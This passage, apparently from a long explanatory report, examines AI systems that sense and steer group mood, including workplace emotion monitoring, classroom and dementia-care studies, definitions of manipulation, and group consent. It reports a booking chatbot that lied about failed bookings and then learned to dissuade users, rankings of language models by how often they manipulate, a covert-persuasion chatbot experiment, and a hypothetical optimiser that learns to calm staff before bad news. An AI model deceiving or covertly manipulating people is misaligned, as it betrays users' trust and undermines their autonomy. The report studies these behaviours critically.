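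If everyone has to share one setting, the system can still avoid disappointing the same person every time. *FinA* (2023) simulated a house in which three people wanted different temperatures. Every six minutes, the controller updated a weighted record of how far the temperature had been from each person's preference over the previous ten hours, and used it to help choose the next setting. A mood system could keep a similar record, but it would have to store hours of data on who was unhappy and when.

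Designers can also combine several goals. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) adds up the costs of inefficiency, discomfort and unfairness, with a weight for each:

total cost = *γG* + *βL* + *αU*

Here *G* is inefficiency, *L* is discomfort and *U* is unfairness. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone has to choose the weights, and a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh any amount of discomfort. A fixed limit on each person's discomfort would prevent that, though in a divided group there may be no setting that satisfies all the limits.

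Kanwal and Tran propose that a system could try to improve people's well-being only within limits on how much it shifts their preferences and beliefs, how far it sets their short-term wants against their deeper values, and how much they regret the result. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that they have not tested. The regret test is its weakest part, because it relies on people's judgement at the end, after the system has had time to change them. Limits can also be too strict, since a system meant to regulate mood could not operate under a rule that forbids any influence on mood.

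Filtering out bad behaviour during training helps only partly. When Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, a booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set. General tests for flattery and toxic language often missed this behaviour.

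Test results from one setting may be a poor guide to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading language models through 13,590 scenarios in six kinds of task and ranked them by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings in different tasks was 0.055, so a model that manipulated less than the others in a negotiation might not do so in another task. A company would have to test a mood facilitator in meetings like its own, which is slow and again means trying it on people.

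A separate check on welfare, such as an anonymous questionnaire about whether people can raise problems, can reveal when the score and the group's interests diverge. It works only if the software never optimises the answers, which means the system can't use some of its most useful data. Someone must also be willing to act on a bad result. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would block future releases if it had concerns about their behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

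## How are these systems used in workplaces, classrooms and care, and how do people respond?

Most emotion-sensing products for workplaces measure employees and report to managers, who decide how to respond. These products carry out only the measurement half of a closed loop. Some call-centre software goes further by prompting workers during a call and continuing to analyse what they say. In classrooms and care, the evidence comes mainly from trials and very small studies, and people rather than software respond to the readings.

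### Coaching in the middle of a call

Suppose Anna answers calls for an insurance company. Software scores the warmth of her voice from 0 to 10, and her employer wants at least 6. After three hours her score drops to 4, and the software displays a prompt to sound warmer. She speaks more warmly, her score rises to 6 and the prompt disappears. The loop is complete, but it regulates how Anna sounds rather than how she feels, and it acts on one person rather than a group.

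Employers already use products like this. *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes call-centre software that records and grades staff's calls and prompts them during calls to sound happier or more empathetic. According to Tech Brew, the insurer MetLife has for years used software that analyses agents' energy, pace and tone. If an agent sounds tired, it displays a picture of a coffee cup. These reports show that the prompts exist, but not whether they make workers or customers feel better.

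### Burger King's headsets

In February 2026, Burger King was testing Patty, a voice assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, in 500 US restaurants. Patty talks to employees through their headsets. Most of its work is unrelated to emotion, such as reciting recipes and warning managers when the drink machine is low. But *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Patty can also track how often staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers.

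Burger King's assistant analyses drive-through conversations from when a car arrives until it leaves, and the company planned to extend it to 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. Managers can ask the assistant how friendly their restaurant is. The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners* reports that the company was still working on analysing tone of voice.

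The friendliness feature counts polite words, which is far simpler than inferring affect. An employee who says "thank you" insincerely gets the same credit as one who means it. The feature only monitors, so a manager has to read the result and decide whether to act.

Burger King told Durbin that the system is meant for coaching and is "not about scoring individuals". A score for the whole restaurant gives individual workers some anonymity, but not much if the same person works the drive-through window every evening.

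Employers can also penalize workers for low scores. Many Domino's delivery drivers have to run an app that rates their driving on each trip from 1 to 100. Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, reports that drivers who score below 85 get a reprimand and that repeated low scores can lock them out of work. The app doesn't rate mood, but managers could start using friendliness scores for discipline in the same way.

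### Meetings and patents

Companies also sell products for monitoring teams. The California committee describes ID badges with microphones and sensors that record conversations and track speech and movement. Another product, Teramind, lets employers set alerts for "toxic" language or tone in messages. Its maker has more than 10,000 client companies, but not all of them necessarily use the alerts. The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor staff, but that includes tracking keystrokes, screenshots and location, so the estimate doesn't measure how many monitor emotion.

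Patents describe more extensive monitoring than current products do. The Irish Times column *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists a Microsoft filing on recording body language and expressions in meetings, and filings by Amazon and Nvidia on inferring emotion from sound. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) reports that Meta has patented a wearable device that would also infer emotion from sound. The device would transcribe a person's speech and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing.

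According to the column, most patents are never commercialised. It also describes a prototype at the office-rental company WeWork that was meant to read moods from cameras and microphones in shared offices. An uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high score, and WeWork never rolled the system out.

*Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) provides the largest set of patent evidence. It covers 86 US applications, filed between 1998 and 2020, that mentioned detecting the emotions of workers or job candidates. The table shows what the systems would do with their estimates. Some applications appear in more than one row.

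| Proposed use of the estimate | Applications, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| Produce a chart or report | 36 |
| Make recommendations to the person measured | 24 |
| Feed into performance evaluations | 19 |
| Judge availability for meetings or manage tasks | 10 |
| Change the person's mood | 7 |
| Motivate the person | 6 |

Only seven systems would act to change mood, for instance by sending "cheer up!" messages, and only three were claimed to identify a group's emotions. In this collection, at least, companies were much more interested in reporting on workers than in regulating how groups feel. Nearly half of the applications (41) gave no information about the data that would train the software, so there is no way to judge whether it would work.

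Some closed-loop systems change how work is allocated. One design would record which call-centre agents are good with angry customers and use this to route later calls. Suppose Anna and a colleague each take ten angry calls a day. If Anna is better at them and the software starts sending her 80%, she will take 16. Customers may be calmer on average, but Anna's job gets worse because she does it well. Boyd and Andalibi warn that such loops could burn out the most skilled workers. An objective function that measures only customers' moods would not account for this harm to workers.

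According to one application, employers could use the estimates to decide whom to lay off. The system described in another would alert the police, medical staff or therapists if it classified someone's mood as "suicidal", "riotous" or "murderous".

### What monitored workers say

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers used software to infer emotions. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine such software added to the monitoring they already had.

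One of the six, a customer service representative, said that when the software rated her as not perky enough, she heard a whisper: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She found the monitoring exhausting. A call-centre worker whose employer analysed webcam recordings said he worried constantly, and that this took energy he could have put into the job.

Sociologists call this effort emotional labour, the work of producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Service workers did it long before software measured it. Roemmich and colleagues found that monitoring gave workers a second reason to do it. They acted cheerful to satisfy their employers and to keep their real feelings private.

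Pretending to be in a better mood could mislead a closed-loop system. Suppose Anna's mood is 4 out of 10 and the software's target is 6. She adds 2 by acting, so the software reads 6. If the acting tires her and her mood falls to 3, she has to add 3 to get the same reading. The software would record steady success while she felt worse and worked harder to hide it.

Some workers thought the software was intrusive even when what it inferred was flattering. One said it might reveal that she was really happy and enjoying her work, and that nobody needed to know that either. Another was content to answer surveys about how she felt, but did not want software to work it out from her writing or her body, because then she could not choose what to say.

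This weakens the common defence that better accuracy will solve the technology's problems. Accuracy would help with some of them. A production supervisor in the study had a face people often misread as stern or upset, and she feared software would make the same mistake. But it would also be harder to hide emotions from a more accurate system. In another study, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues argue that some harms would persist even if developers dealt with inaccuracy and bias. Workers in that study expected either to comply with the monitoring, partly by managing their emotions, or to refuse it, for example by quitting.

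Of the six workers with direct experience, only the call-centre worker said that his employer had asked for consent. He said staff felt they had to sign to keep their jobs, and a colleague who would not sign willingly had to leave. He also described a colleague whose performance review included emotion data suggesting dissatisfaction with the job. Managers then began to doubt whether that person was capable of doing it.

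Monitoring intended to protect well-being may harm it. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that one participant in its research, who had several health conditions, expected that knowing about the monitoring would damage their mental health. Another, with a diagnosed mental health condition, feared losing their job over it.

Workers did see some benefits. The production supervisor thought detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, said in the August column that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers did not use them for "negative feedback". He also said workers would resist less if they had a say in the decision.

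All of this evidence shows what can happen, but not how often. Fifteen interviews cannot show what share of monitored workers feel this way, and nine of the 15 interviewees were describing a hypothetical situation. The interviews also don't measure whether stress rose after monitoring began. A staged rollout like Burger King's would allow a stronger test. The company could randomly choose which restaurants get the friendliness feature first, then compare their staff turnover and anonymous stress ratings with those of restaurants still waiting for it.

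### Headbands in the classroom

The best-known classroom trial measured attention rather than emotion. In 2019, a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, tried EEG headbands made by BrainCo. A light on the front changed colour to show whether the software rated the pupil as focused or distracted, and the scores went to the teacher's computer. The local education authority halted the trial that autumn after an outcry over privacy.

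The headbands did not adjust the lesson, so the teacher had to close the loop. The lights could still affect pupils if the teacher did nothing. Pupils could not see their own lights, but anyone facing them could, and a child who knows this has a reason to look attentive or to worry about being inattentive.

Teachers could use the same scores to adjust a lesson or to discipline individual pupils. If 20 of 30 pupils appear distracted, the teacher might explain the topic another way, which requires only a class average. A teacher who looks only at the two lowest scores may be inclined to tell those two children off, which requires a record of every child's brain signals. Both uses assume that the headband measures attention well, but a child who isn't listening may be thinking hard about something else.

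Software in a classroom can also monitor the teacher. One of the six workers in Roemmich's study with direct experience of emotion monitoring taught remotely, and software analysed her voice and face as part of her performance metrics. She lowered her voice and controlled her expressions to hide stress and her disagreement with an automated lesson plan from the software. Her employer told teachers that they were not expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired. This is only one teacher's account, but it describes an employer using software measurements to try to change how teachers felt about its lesson plans, which is a more direct attempt to change feelings than anything in the Chinese trial.

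### Moments of connection in dementia

People who cannot say how they feel could benefit most. A man with severe dementia may enjoy his daughter's visit but be unable to tell her. If she relies on words to know whether they are connecting, she may gradually stop trying. A signal from his body that he is enjoying the visit could give her a reason to continue.

In *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony for Detecting Moments of Connection in Persons With Dementia*, Fu, Incio-Serra and colleagues (2021) tested whether skin conductance could be used to detect moments of connection. They recorded a 34-minute movement session led by two dancers and a musician, and analysed three pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and a dancer or researcher. In one exercise, the partners pushed against each other while live music set the pace. In another, a man with dementia began to copy his partner's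 arm movements as they danced. Two ethnographers used video and notes to identify seven moments of connection, lasting from 44 seconds to just over two and a half minutes.

The first measure tested whether the partners' skin conductance was rising and falling together. Software computed many correlations over short windows and combined them:

*S* = ln(sum of the positive correlations / size of the sum of the negative ones)

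If the positive correlations add up to 12 and the negative ones to −4, *S* is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the two sums are the same size, *S* is 0. In two of the seven moments, the score was positive most of the time, but it changed sign during three others and was negative throughout another. Two people can evidently be connected while their arousal moves in opposite directions, perhaps because one is concentrating as the other relaxes.

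The second measure, based on information theory, estimated how much one partner's recent signal helped to predict the other's next changes. The researchers computed this in both directions and compared the results:

*A* = (*N*₁₂ − *N*₂₁) / (*N*₁₂ + *N*₂₁)

Here *N*₁₂ is how much the first person's signal helps predict the second's, and *N*₂₁ is the reverse. With values of 0.03 and 0.01, *A* is 0.5, so the first person leads. This measure was consistently high in two moments when the first was negative or changed sign.

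The measure also indicated a strong influence from the able-bodied partners on the people with dementia in an exercise where the partners were not interacting and everyone followed the lead dancer individually. Fu and colleagues recognise that a shared leader can produce this result. A care home that used the measure to find moments of connection could therefore pick out any group exercise class, even if the participants were not interacting.

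Other details make the successes less convincing. For each pair, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest values. They used 60-second windows, which are longer than three of the seven moments. Pushing against someone is also physical exertion, which makes people sweat.

The participants with dementia were at a mild to moderate stage, understood the instructions and knew where they were. Researchers could ask people at this stage when they felt connected and compare their answers with the signals, but Fu and colleagues relied on observers instead. Without that comparison, no one can tell whether the measure reveals anything about the feelings of people who can no longer answer.

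### Music therapy with children who do not speak

Samadani, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Neurophysiological Synchrony Between Children With Severe Physical Disabilities and Their Parents*, studied ten non-speaking people aged 3 to 26, each with a parent. Nearly all the pairs attended ten 15-minute sessions. A therapist sang and played to the child while the parent watched by live video from a separate area. The child and parent both wore EEG headsets.

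The therapist ran the closed loop in these sessions herself. She observed how alert the child seemed, matched the rhythm, tempo and loudness of the music to that, and mirrored the child's movements and sounds. She also worked the child's name into the songs. She did not use the EEG readings to make these choices. Music therapists often start by matching a patient's state and then change the music gradually to shift that state. Software could imitate the changes in tempo, but it would need a good estimate of the child's state to time them.

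Brain synchrony between child and parent was higher during the music than in the three quiet minutes beforehand. In almost all pairs, it also rose over the session, most often between the front right of the child's brain and the front left of the parent's. The researchers suggest that the parents were emotionally attuned to their children's experience.

That may be so, but the music is a simpler explanation, because parent and child heard the same songs at the same time and the comparison period had no music. The parents' brain signals helped to predict the children's even though the children could neither see nor hear their parents, which also points to the music. Samadani and colleagues suggest that parents may have anticipated their children's responses to familiar songs. If so, the measure can indicate that a parent is influencing a child even when that is impossible.

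The increase over the session is also less certain than it looks. The researchers tested it by shuffling the readings, which is too weak a test here because each 20-second reading shared 18 seconds with the next.

A useful control would be a stranger who watched the same child on the same video feed. If the stranger's brain signals matched the child's as closely as the parent's did, the synchrony would reflect the music and the video rather than the bond. A closer match with the parent would matter because parents of children who cannot speak or gesture have few other signs that they and their child are sharing an experience.

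### From measuring to acting in care

The two care studies tested sensing but did not measure whether anyone felt better. Systems that act on people in care are at an earlier stage. Eindhoven's lighting project and Ohio State's platform both extend to care settings, but neither provides evidence that sensor-controlled rooms improve patients' moods.

A cautious first step would be to use the signals to alert a carer instead of controlling a lamp. A small light could come on when the father's arousal changes, and his daughter could then look at his face, recall what she had just said and decide whether to repeat it. If a light driven by previously recorded signals helped just as much, the benefit would come from her paying closer attention to him, which doesn't require a sensor.

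Full automation would be riskier for him than for an office worker, because he may be unable to complain or leave the room if the software misclassifies his distress as excitement and plays louder music. The rise in his arousal could also look like success.

### Who sets the target, and who can leave

The table compares the main cases by who controls them and who stands to gain.

| Setting | Who chooses the target | Who stands to benefit | Who can leave |
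|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre coaching | The employer | The employer and customers, and workers if the advice helps them | Workers, usually by giving up the job |
| Burger King's headsets | The company | The company and customers | Workers, in the same way |
| Classroom headbands | The school and the supplier | Teachers and parents, and pupils if lessons improve | Pupils only if adults agree |
| Dementia movement session | The dancers who led it | Participants and their carers | Participants, though some may need help |
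| Music therapy | The therapist, using songs the family suggested | The child and parent | The child only with an adult's help |

In the workplaces, the people who choose the target can gain even if the people being measured feel worse. In music therapy, the therapist and parent choose the target for the child, but the session has little purpose unless the child benefits. Several rows of the table involve people who cannot leave, so that alone does not separate good uses from bad ones. When people cannot leave, someone else has to notice if the system is doing harm and be willing to switch it off.

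The settings also differ in what the sensors replace. Office workers can usually say how they feel, and those who won't tell their employer often don't trust what it will do with the answer. An anonymous survey, or a change in how managers respond to complaints, would address that directly. A child who has never spoken may be unable to answer any question about their feelings, which makes an imperfect signal more valuable and its mistakes much harder to detect. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* reports that the state's legislature voted in August 2026 to ban such inferences about workers' emotions, but the case for studying them in care is separate.

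## When is changing a group's mood manipulation?

A teacher dims the lights after a noisy break, a shop plays slow music so customers stay longer, and a manager opens a tense meeting with a joke. All three change how a group feels without giving anyone a reason to feel differently, yet few people would call the teacher or the manager manipulative.

A closed-loop system can use the same methods, but it keeps adjusting to people's responses, while the manager tells one joke and moves on. It may find that a team is easiest to calm just after lunch, a pattern the team doesn't know about. People may also fail to notice lamps dimming over half an hour, though they would notice a joke.

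An ordinary nudge is a fixed change in how someone presents a choice, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Adaptive software can keep redesigning the nudge for each person, using what it learns about their weaknesses. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) calls such software a "highly personalised choice environment", a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Karen Yeung.

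### A calm room before a pay cut

Suppose a company plans to announce a 10% pay cut at eleven and wants staff to sign new contracts before they leave the room. From half past ten, an AI system makes the lighting warmer and dimmer and plays slow music. Wristband readings show which changes calm people, and by eleven the group's mean arousal has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. The manager then reads out accurate figures, answers questions truthfully and threatens nobody, and most people sign.

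Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally steering people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. The calm room fits this definition if the staff don't know about it. A sign saying "This room adjusts to keep you comfortable" would not change that, because Susser and colleagues think people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. Few companies would put up an adequate sign, which would have to say something like "We are calming you because we are about to cut your pay".

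Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence because manipulation is often obvious. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Under this definition, if Anna notices the lamps, the company has manipulated her four colleagues but not her, although it did the same thing to all five. The definition could also encourage the wrong remedy, training staff to notice the lamps instead of stopping the company from using them this way.

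Susser and colleagues can reply that the company still attempted to manipulate Anna. This partly answers the objection, since an attempt can also be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the father's guilt trip seems manipulative even when he does it openly and it works.

### Reason, emotion and weakness

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, explains why this definition is hard to get right. If it covers only influence that bypasses reasoning completely, as people imagine hypnosis does, it excludes the calm room, because the staff hear the figures and can think about them. Broadening it to any non-rational influence would include the room, but also dressing well for a job interview.

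The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests an in-between view, that influence is manipulative only if it is non-rational and makes people's deliberation worse. Whether the calm room makes deliberation worse is a factual question. Calm might help staff read the contract carefully, or it might stop them asking why the directors are keeping their bonuses.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks instead at the influencer's intent. He thinks emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters, as fear does when a tornado is approaching. In his view, manipulating people's emotions means trying to move those emotions away from what the influencer believes is appropriate. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only regret is called for.

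By this test, the company manipulates its staff if the manager thinks they would be right to be angry and uses the lamps to prevent it. Using the lamps is what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling" if the manager sincerely believes that panic would keep the staff from understanding the offer. He concedes that outsiders can rarely tell whether they are seeing manipulation or counselling.

Intentions are even harder to find when software is involved. Suppose the company told the system only to raise staff ratings of meetings, and the system learned by itself to calm staff before bad news. Nobody intended to lead the staff astray, so this would not be a manipulative action in Noggle's sense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a broader view, in which an AI system can also manipulate people because its objective function was badly specified.

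Several definitions of manipulation include exploiting weakness. An early one, by Joel Rudinow, covers deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness. Responding to slow music is hardly a weakness. But the company would be exploiting a weakness if it used the wristbands to find the hour when staff were too tired to argue, and scheduled the announcement for then. Without the measurements, it might not know when that hour was.

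### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk's own definition is that a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons to do so. The company chose the lamps because they lowered the readings, and would have chosen them whether or not they helped anyone see a reason to accept the cut. Under this definition, the calm room is manipulative even if the staff know about it.

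In the later *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) drops the requirement that somebody intends the influence. Klenk argues that a video site's recommendation system can manipulate because its function is to keep people watching and it selects videos without regard to showing them reasons to watch. A closed-loop mood system that keeps whatever improves its score fits this description closely.

The teacher who dims the lights also fits Klenk's definition, however. Klenk accepts that manipulation in his sense can be permissible, as it often is between parents and young children, and he acknowledges the risk of labelling too many AI systems manipulative. His is the best of these definitions for identifying what an optimiser does, but it isn't enough to determine whether the optimiser does anything wrong. That also depends on whose interests the calm serves and what it keeps people from doing.

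### The case for setting the mood

Every room has lighting, so somebody's choices always affect the mood. There may be no neutral mood to compare with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises a similar problem for preferences, because the way they would change without a system may itself be undesirable.

But influence that is unavoidable in general can still be wrong in a particular case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, having to choose some brightness doesn't justify choosing the one that gets the most signatures.

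People also constantly regulate one another's feelings, and cooperation would be harder if they didn't. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to ease a conversation as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Fischer (2022), in *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media*, defines manipulation as changing how pleasant or unpleasant an option feels, and also denies that it is wrong by default. This is a good defence of a manager who announces the cut gently. But staff can hear the gentle tone and allow for it, and the manager may use it only to make the news easier to bear, whereas the lamps in the example are harder to notice and serve to get contracts signed.

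A mood system can also increase autonomy, the ability to make decisions for reasons one recognises as one's own. Someone who panics in meetings might ask for a calmer room so that she can say what she thinks. She knows why she feels calm, so an objection from Susser and colleagues doesn't apply to her. They hold that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand their own motives.

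Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and autonomous at the same time. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that helps her question social conventions. She ends up dropping several old friends and training for a triathlon. She fully endorses her new life, yet the app seems to have too much power over her. Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy, rather than assume it does because it is called manipulative.

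The example works only if the reader shares their intuition about Cordula. Her endorsement would also be weaker evidence of autonomy if the app had gradually changed what she wanted. Still, it is reasonable to judge a mood system partly by whether its users chose it and can explain what it does for them. Their choice covers only the purpose they had in mind, so staff who asked for a calming room to help with deadlines have not agreed to its use in helping their employer cut their pay.

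### The Facebook experiment

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock describe an experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. It ran for one week in January 2012. Software classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It left out some positive posts for one group of users and some negative posts for another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random.

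The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users wrote themselves. The table shows the changes compared with the control groups.

| Posts removed from the feed | Change in positive words, as a share of all words | Change in negative words, as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

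The largest change was one fewer positive word per thousand. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so roughly one positive word was lost for every five people. The effects were tiny, from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that they still mattered, because even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That argument depends on Facebook's size and does not apply to a room of five people.

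Removing emotional posts also made people write less. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than the control group. A company that optimised for activity would therefore have a reason to keep emotional posts in feeds, regardless of their effect on users' moods.

The dispute was mainly about consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that US rules on research with human subjects did not bind Facebook, a private company. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully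 respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

The experiment doesn't neatly fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence on decisions, because the influence was hidden but the researchers were not steering users towards a particular choice. People can evidently have good reason to object to a covert change in their emotions even if it isn't manipulation in this sense and has almost no effect.

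### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A newer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested whether covert influence changes opinions. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was an opening in the conversation. The others kept the normal version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end of the eight weeks.

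Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a simple measure of support for a specific payment, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, though the covert effect on the full scale was just significant in a one-sided test.

The effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. Among those who did encounter the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Brief asides seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also sensed that something was wrong. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

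These results are a reason not to assume that influence is powerful just because it is hidden, but they are weaker evidence about mood. Velez and colleagues measured opinions, not feelings, and the chatbot talked to one person at a time. It had to wait for the right subject to come up, whereas lamps affect everyone in the room as soon as they are switched on. A change of opinion also had to last until the final survey to be counted, whereas calm could affect a decision even if it faded right after people signed. A more direct test would offer volunteers a poor deal in either an ordinary room or a calming one, then compare how many accepted it and how many regretted it a week later.

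The open conversation may also have been manipulative. The chatbot argued against each person's view of basic income, whether they supported or opposed it. By Klenk's definition, even good arguments can be manipulative if the persuader chooses them only for their persuasive effect. Openness gives people a chance to resist, but it doesn't show that the persuader cares whether they have a reason to agree.

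### What a group loses when its anger fades

If emotions draw attention to what matters, as Noggle argues, a system that reduces anger about a pay cut can make each person less attentive to the cut. In a group, visible anger also lets people find out that others share their objection.

Suppose all five colleagues think the cut is unfair, but none knows what the others think. Anna will object if her anger reaches 6 out of 10. Ben will object once one other person has, the third colleague once two have, and so on. The news raises Anna's anger to 7, so she speaks up, the others follow one by one, and all five refuse to sign.

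If the lamps lower everyone's anger by 1.5 points, Anna's reaches only 5.5. She doesn't object, so nobody else does, and the number of objections falls from five to none. If Anna's anger had been at 9, the same reduction would not have changed the outcome. The average change in mood is therefore a poor guide to the change in what a group does, because even a small average change can prevent every objection.

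The manager loses information too, and may take the silence for acceptance and cut pay again next year. Staff who feel calm may also wrongly conclude that the cut doesn't bother them much.

None of this requires lying to anyone. Klenk retells a wartime case from Krstić and Saville in which American soldiers would fight only if they all knew that nobody would defect. Japanese propagandists promised to treat Black defectors well. The Black soldiers knew this was a trick, but the white soldiers couldn't be sure that the Black soldiers knew, and the resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the Black units. The propaganda worked by changing what the soldiers expected of one another. A room that hides people's anger from their colleagues could weaken a group in a similar way, even if every figure in the announcement is true.

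Shared anger isn't always well founded. Fischer describes how Donald Trump's campaign used false claims of a stolen election in 2020 to stir up anger, fear and mistrust, which ended in the riot at the US Capitol. A drunken fight outside a pub doesn't usually express a grievance that the crowd needs to act on either, so the attempt to calm Eindhoven's Stratumseind with light carried little risk of suppressing one. The risk would be greater if the council used the same lamps on a demonstration outside the town hall, because it would be calming people who were angry with the council itself.

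The company in the pay-cut case has the same conflict of interest, which it could avoid by switching the system off whenever it announces a decision that staff may want to oppose. The manager could still break the news kindly and give people a few days to talk to one another before they sign.

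## Who can consent for a group, and how can its members keep control?

Suppose ten people share an open-plan office, and their employer offers lighting that adjusts to the group's arousal, as measured by wristbands. Nine agree to wear one and Anna refuses. Her refusal keeps the company from recording her heartbeat with a wristband, but she still sits under the lights, and the company can still infer something about her from her colleagues' readings.

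*Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) describes BrainNet, an experiment in which three people with linked brains played a game resembling Tetris. Software read the brain signals of two "senders" and passed their decisions to a "receiver" as magnetic pulses. These kinds of participation differ in what a person has to agree to. A sender has to agree to be recorded and a receiver to be stimulated, and Anna is like a receiver who never agreed.

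### What nine people reveal about the tenth

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) distinguishes three ways in which other people's disclosures can expose someone, and all three could apply to Anna. If her closest friend at work is upset (a social tie), or people with the same job are (a similarity), software might guess that she is upset too. It can also identify her by how she differs from the others. If nine wristbands indicate calm while a microphone picks up an angry voice, the voice is probably Anna's.

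How much the others reveal depends on how closely people's feelings move together. If the arousal of any two people in the office has a correlation of *ρ*, the share of the variation in Anna's arousal that software could predict from *n* colleagues is

*R*² = *nρ*² / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the correlation between any two people's arousal is 0.3, one colleague's arousal predicts 9% of the variation in Anna's, four colleagues' predicts 19% and nine colleagues' predicts 24%. The figure could not pass 30%, however many people joined. These predictions are too rough to tell how Anna feels at a given moment, though a manager might act on them anyway. Persuading one colleague to refuse with her would hardly help, because data from eight people reveal almost as much as data from nine.

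*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that once the people who consent to share their data are a representative sample, a company gains little from asking the rest. The retailer Target, for example, studied the purchases of the few customers who had used its baby shower registry, then searched for the same pattern among other customers to find those who were probably pregnant.

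In related work, Garcia found that predictions of people's sexual orientation and relationship status improved as an online social network grew and as its users became more willing to share their contact lists. Mood changes much faster than either, so it should be harder to predict from other people's data.

Bota, Zhang and colleagues analysed recordings that are a closer comparison. Other people's feelings helped predict a viewer's feelings when everyone watched the same film, but were much less useful for predicting a partner's feelings in a debate. If a system can estimate the rest of the group's feelings well, it may therefore be able to infer the feelings of someone who refuses consent more easily during a presentation than during an argument.

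Data from a team's past can also improve predictions about its members. In *Pseudo-Label Augmentation for Affect Sensing in Small Collaborative Groups*, Seikavandi, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 40 people in ten groups of four. Adding estimated labels from a team's earlier tasks improved predictions for its later tasks, but the benefit disappeared for teams new to the software. The software used each person's own signals, so the study doesn't show what it could infer about someone who refused to share theirs. The result does matter for people who change their minds, because if Ben takes off his wristband after three months, the software keeps what it learned from him unless the company retrains it without his data.

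### Facts about the group, and sensors nobody wears

Even if nobody can identify an individual's readings, the group's score may still be sensitive. A manager who learns that the night shift is angry could break up the shift without knowing who is angriest. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that debates about privacy focus too much on individuals and ignore the protection people need as groups.

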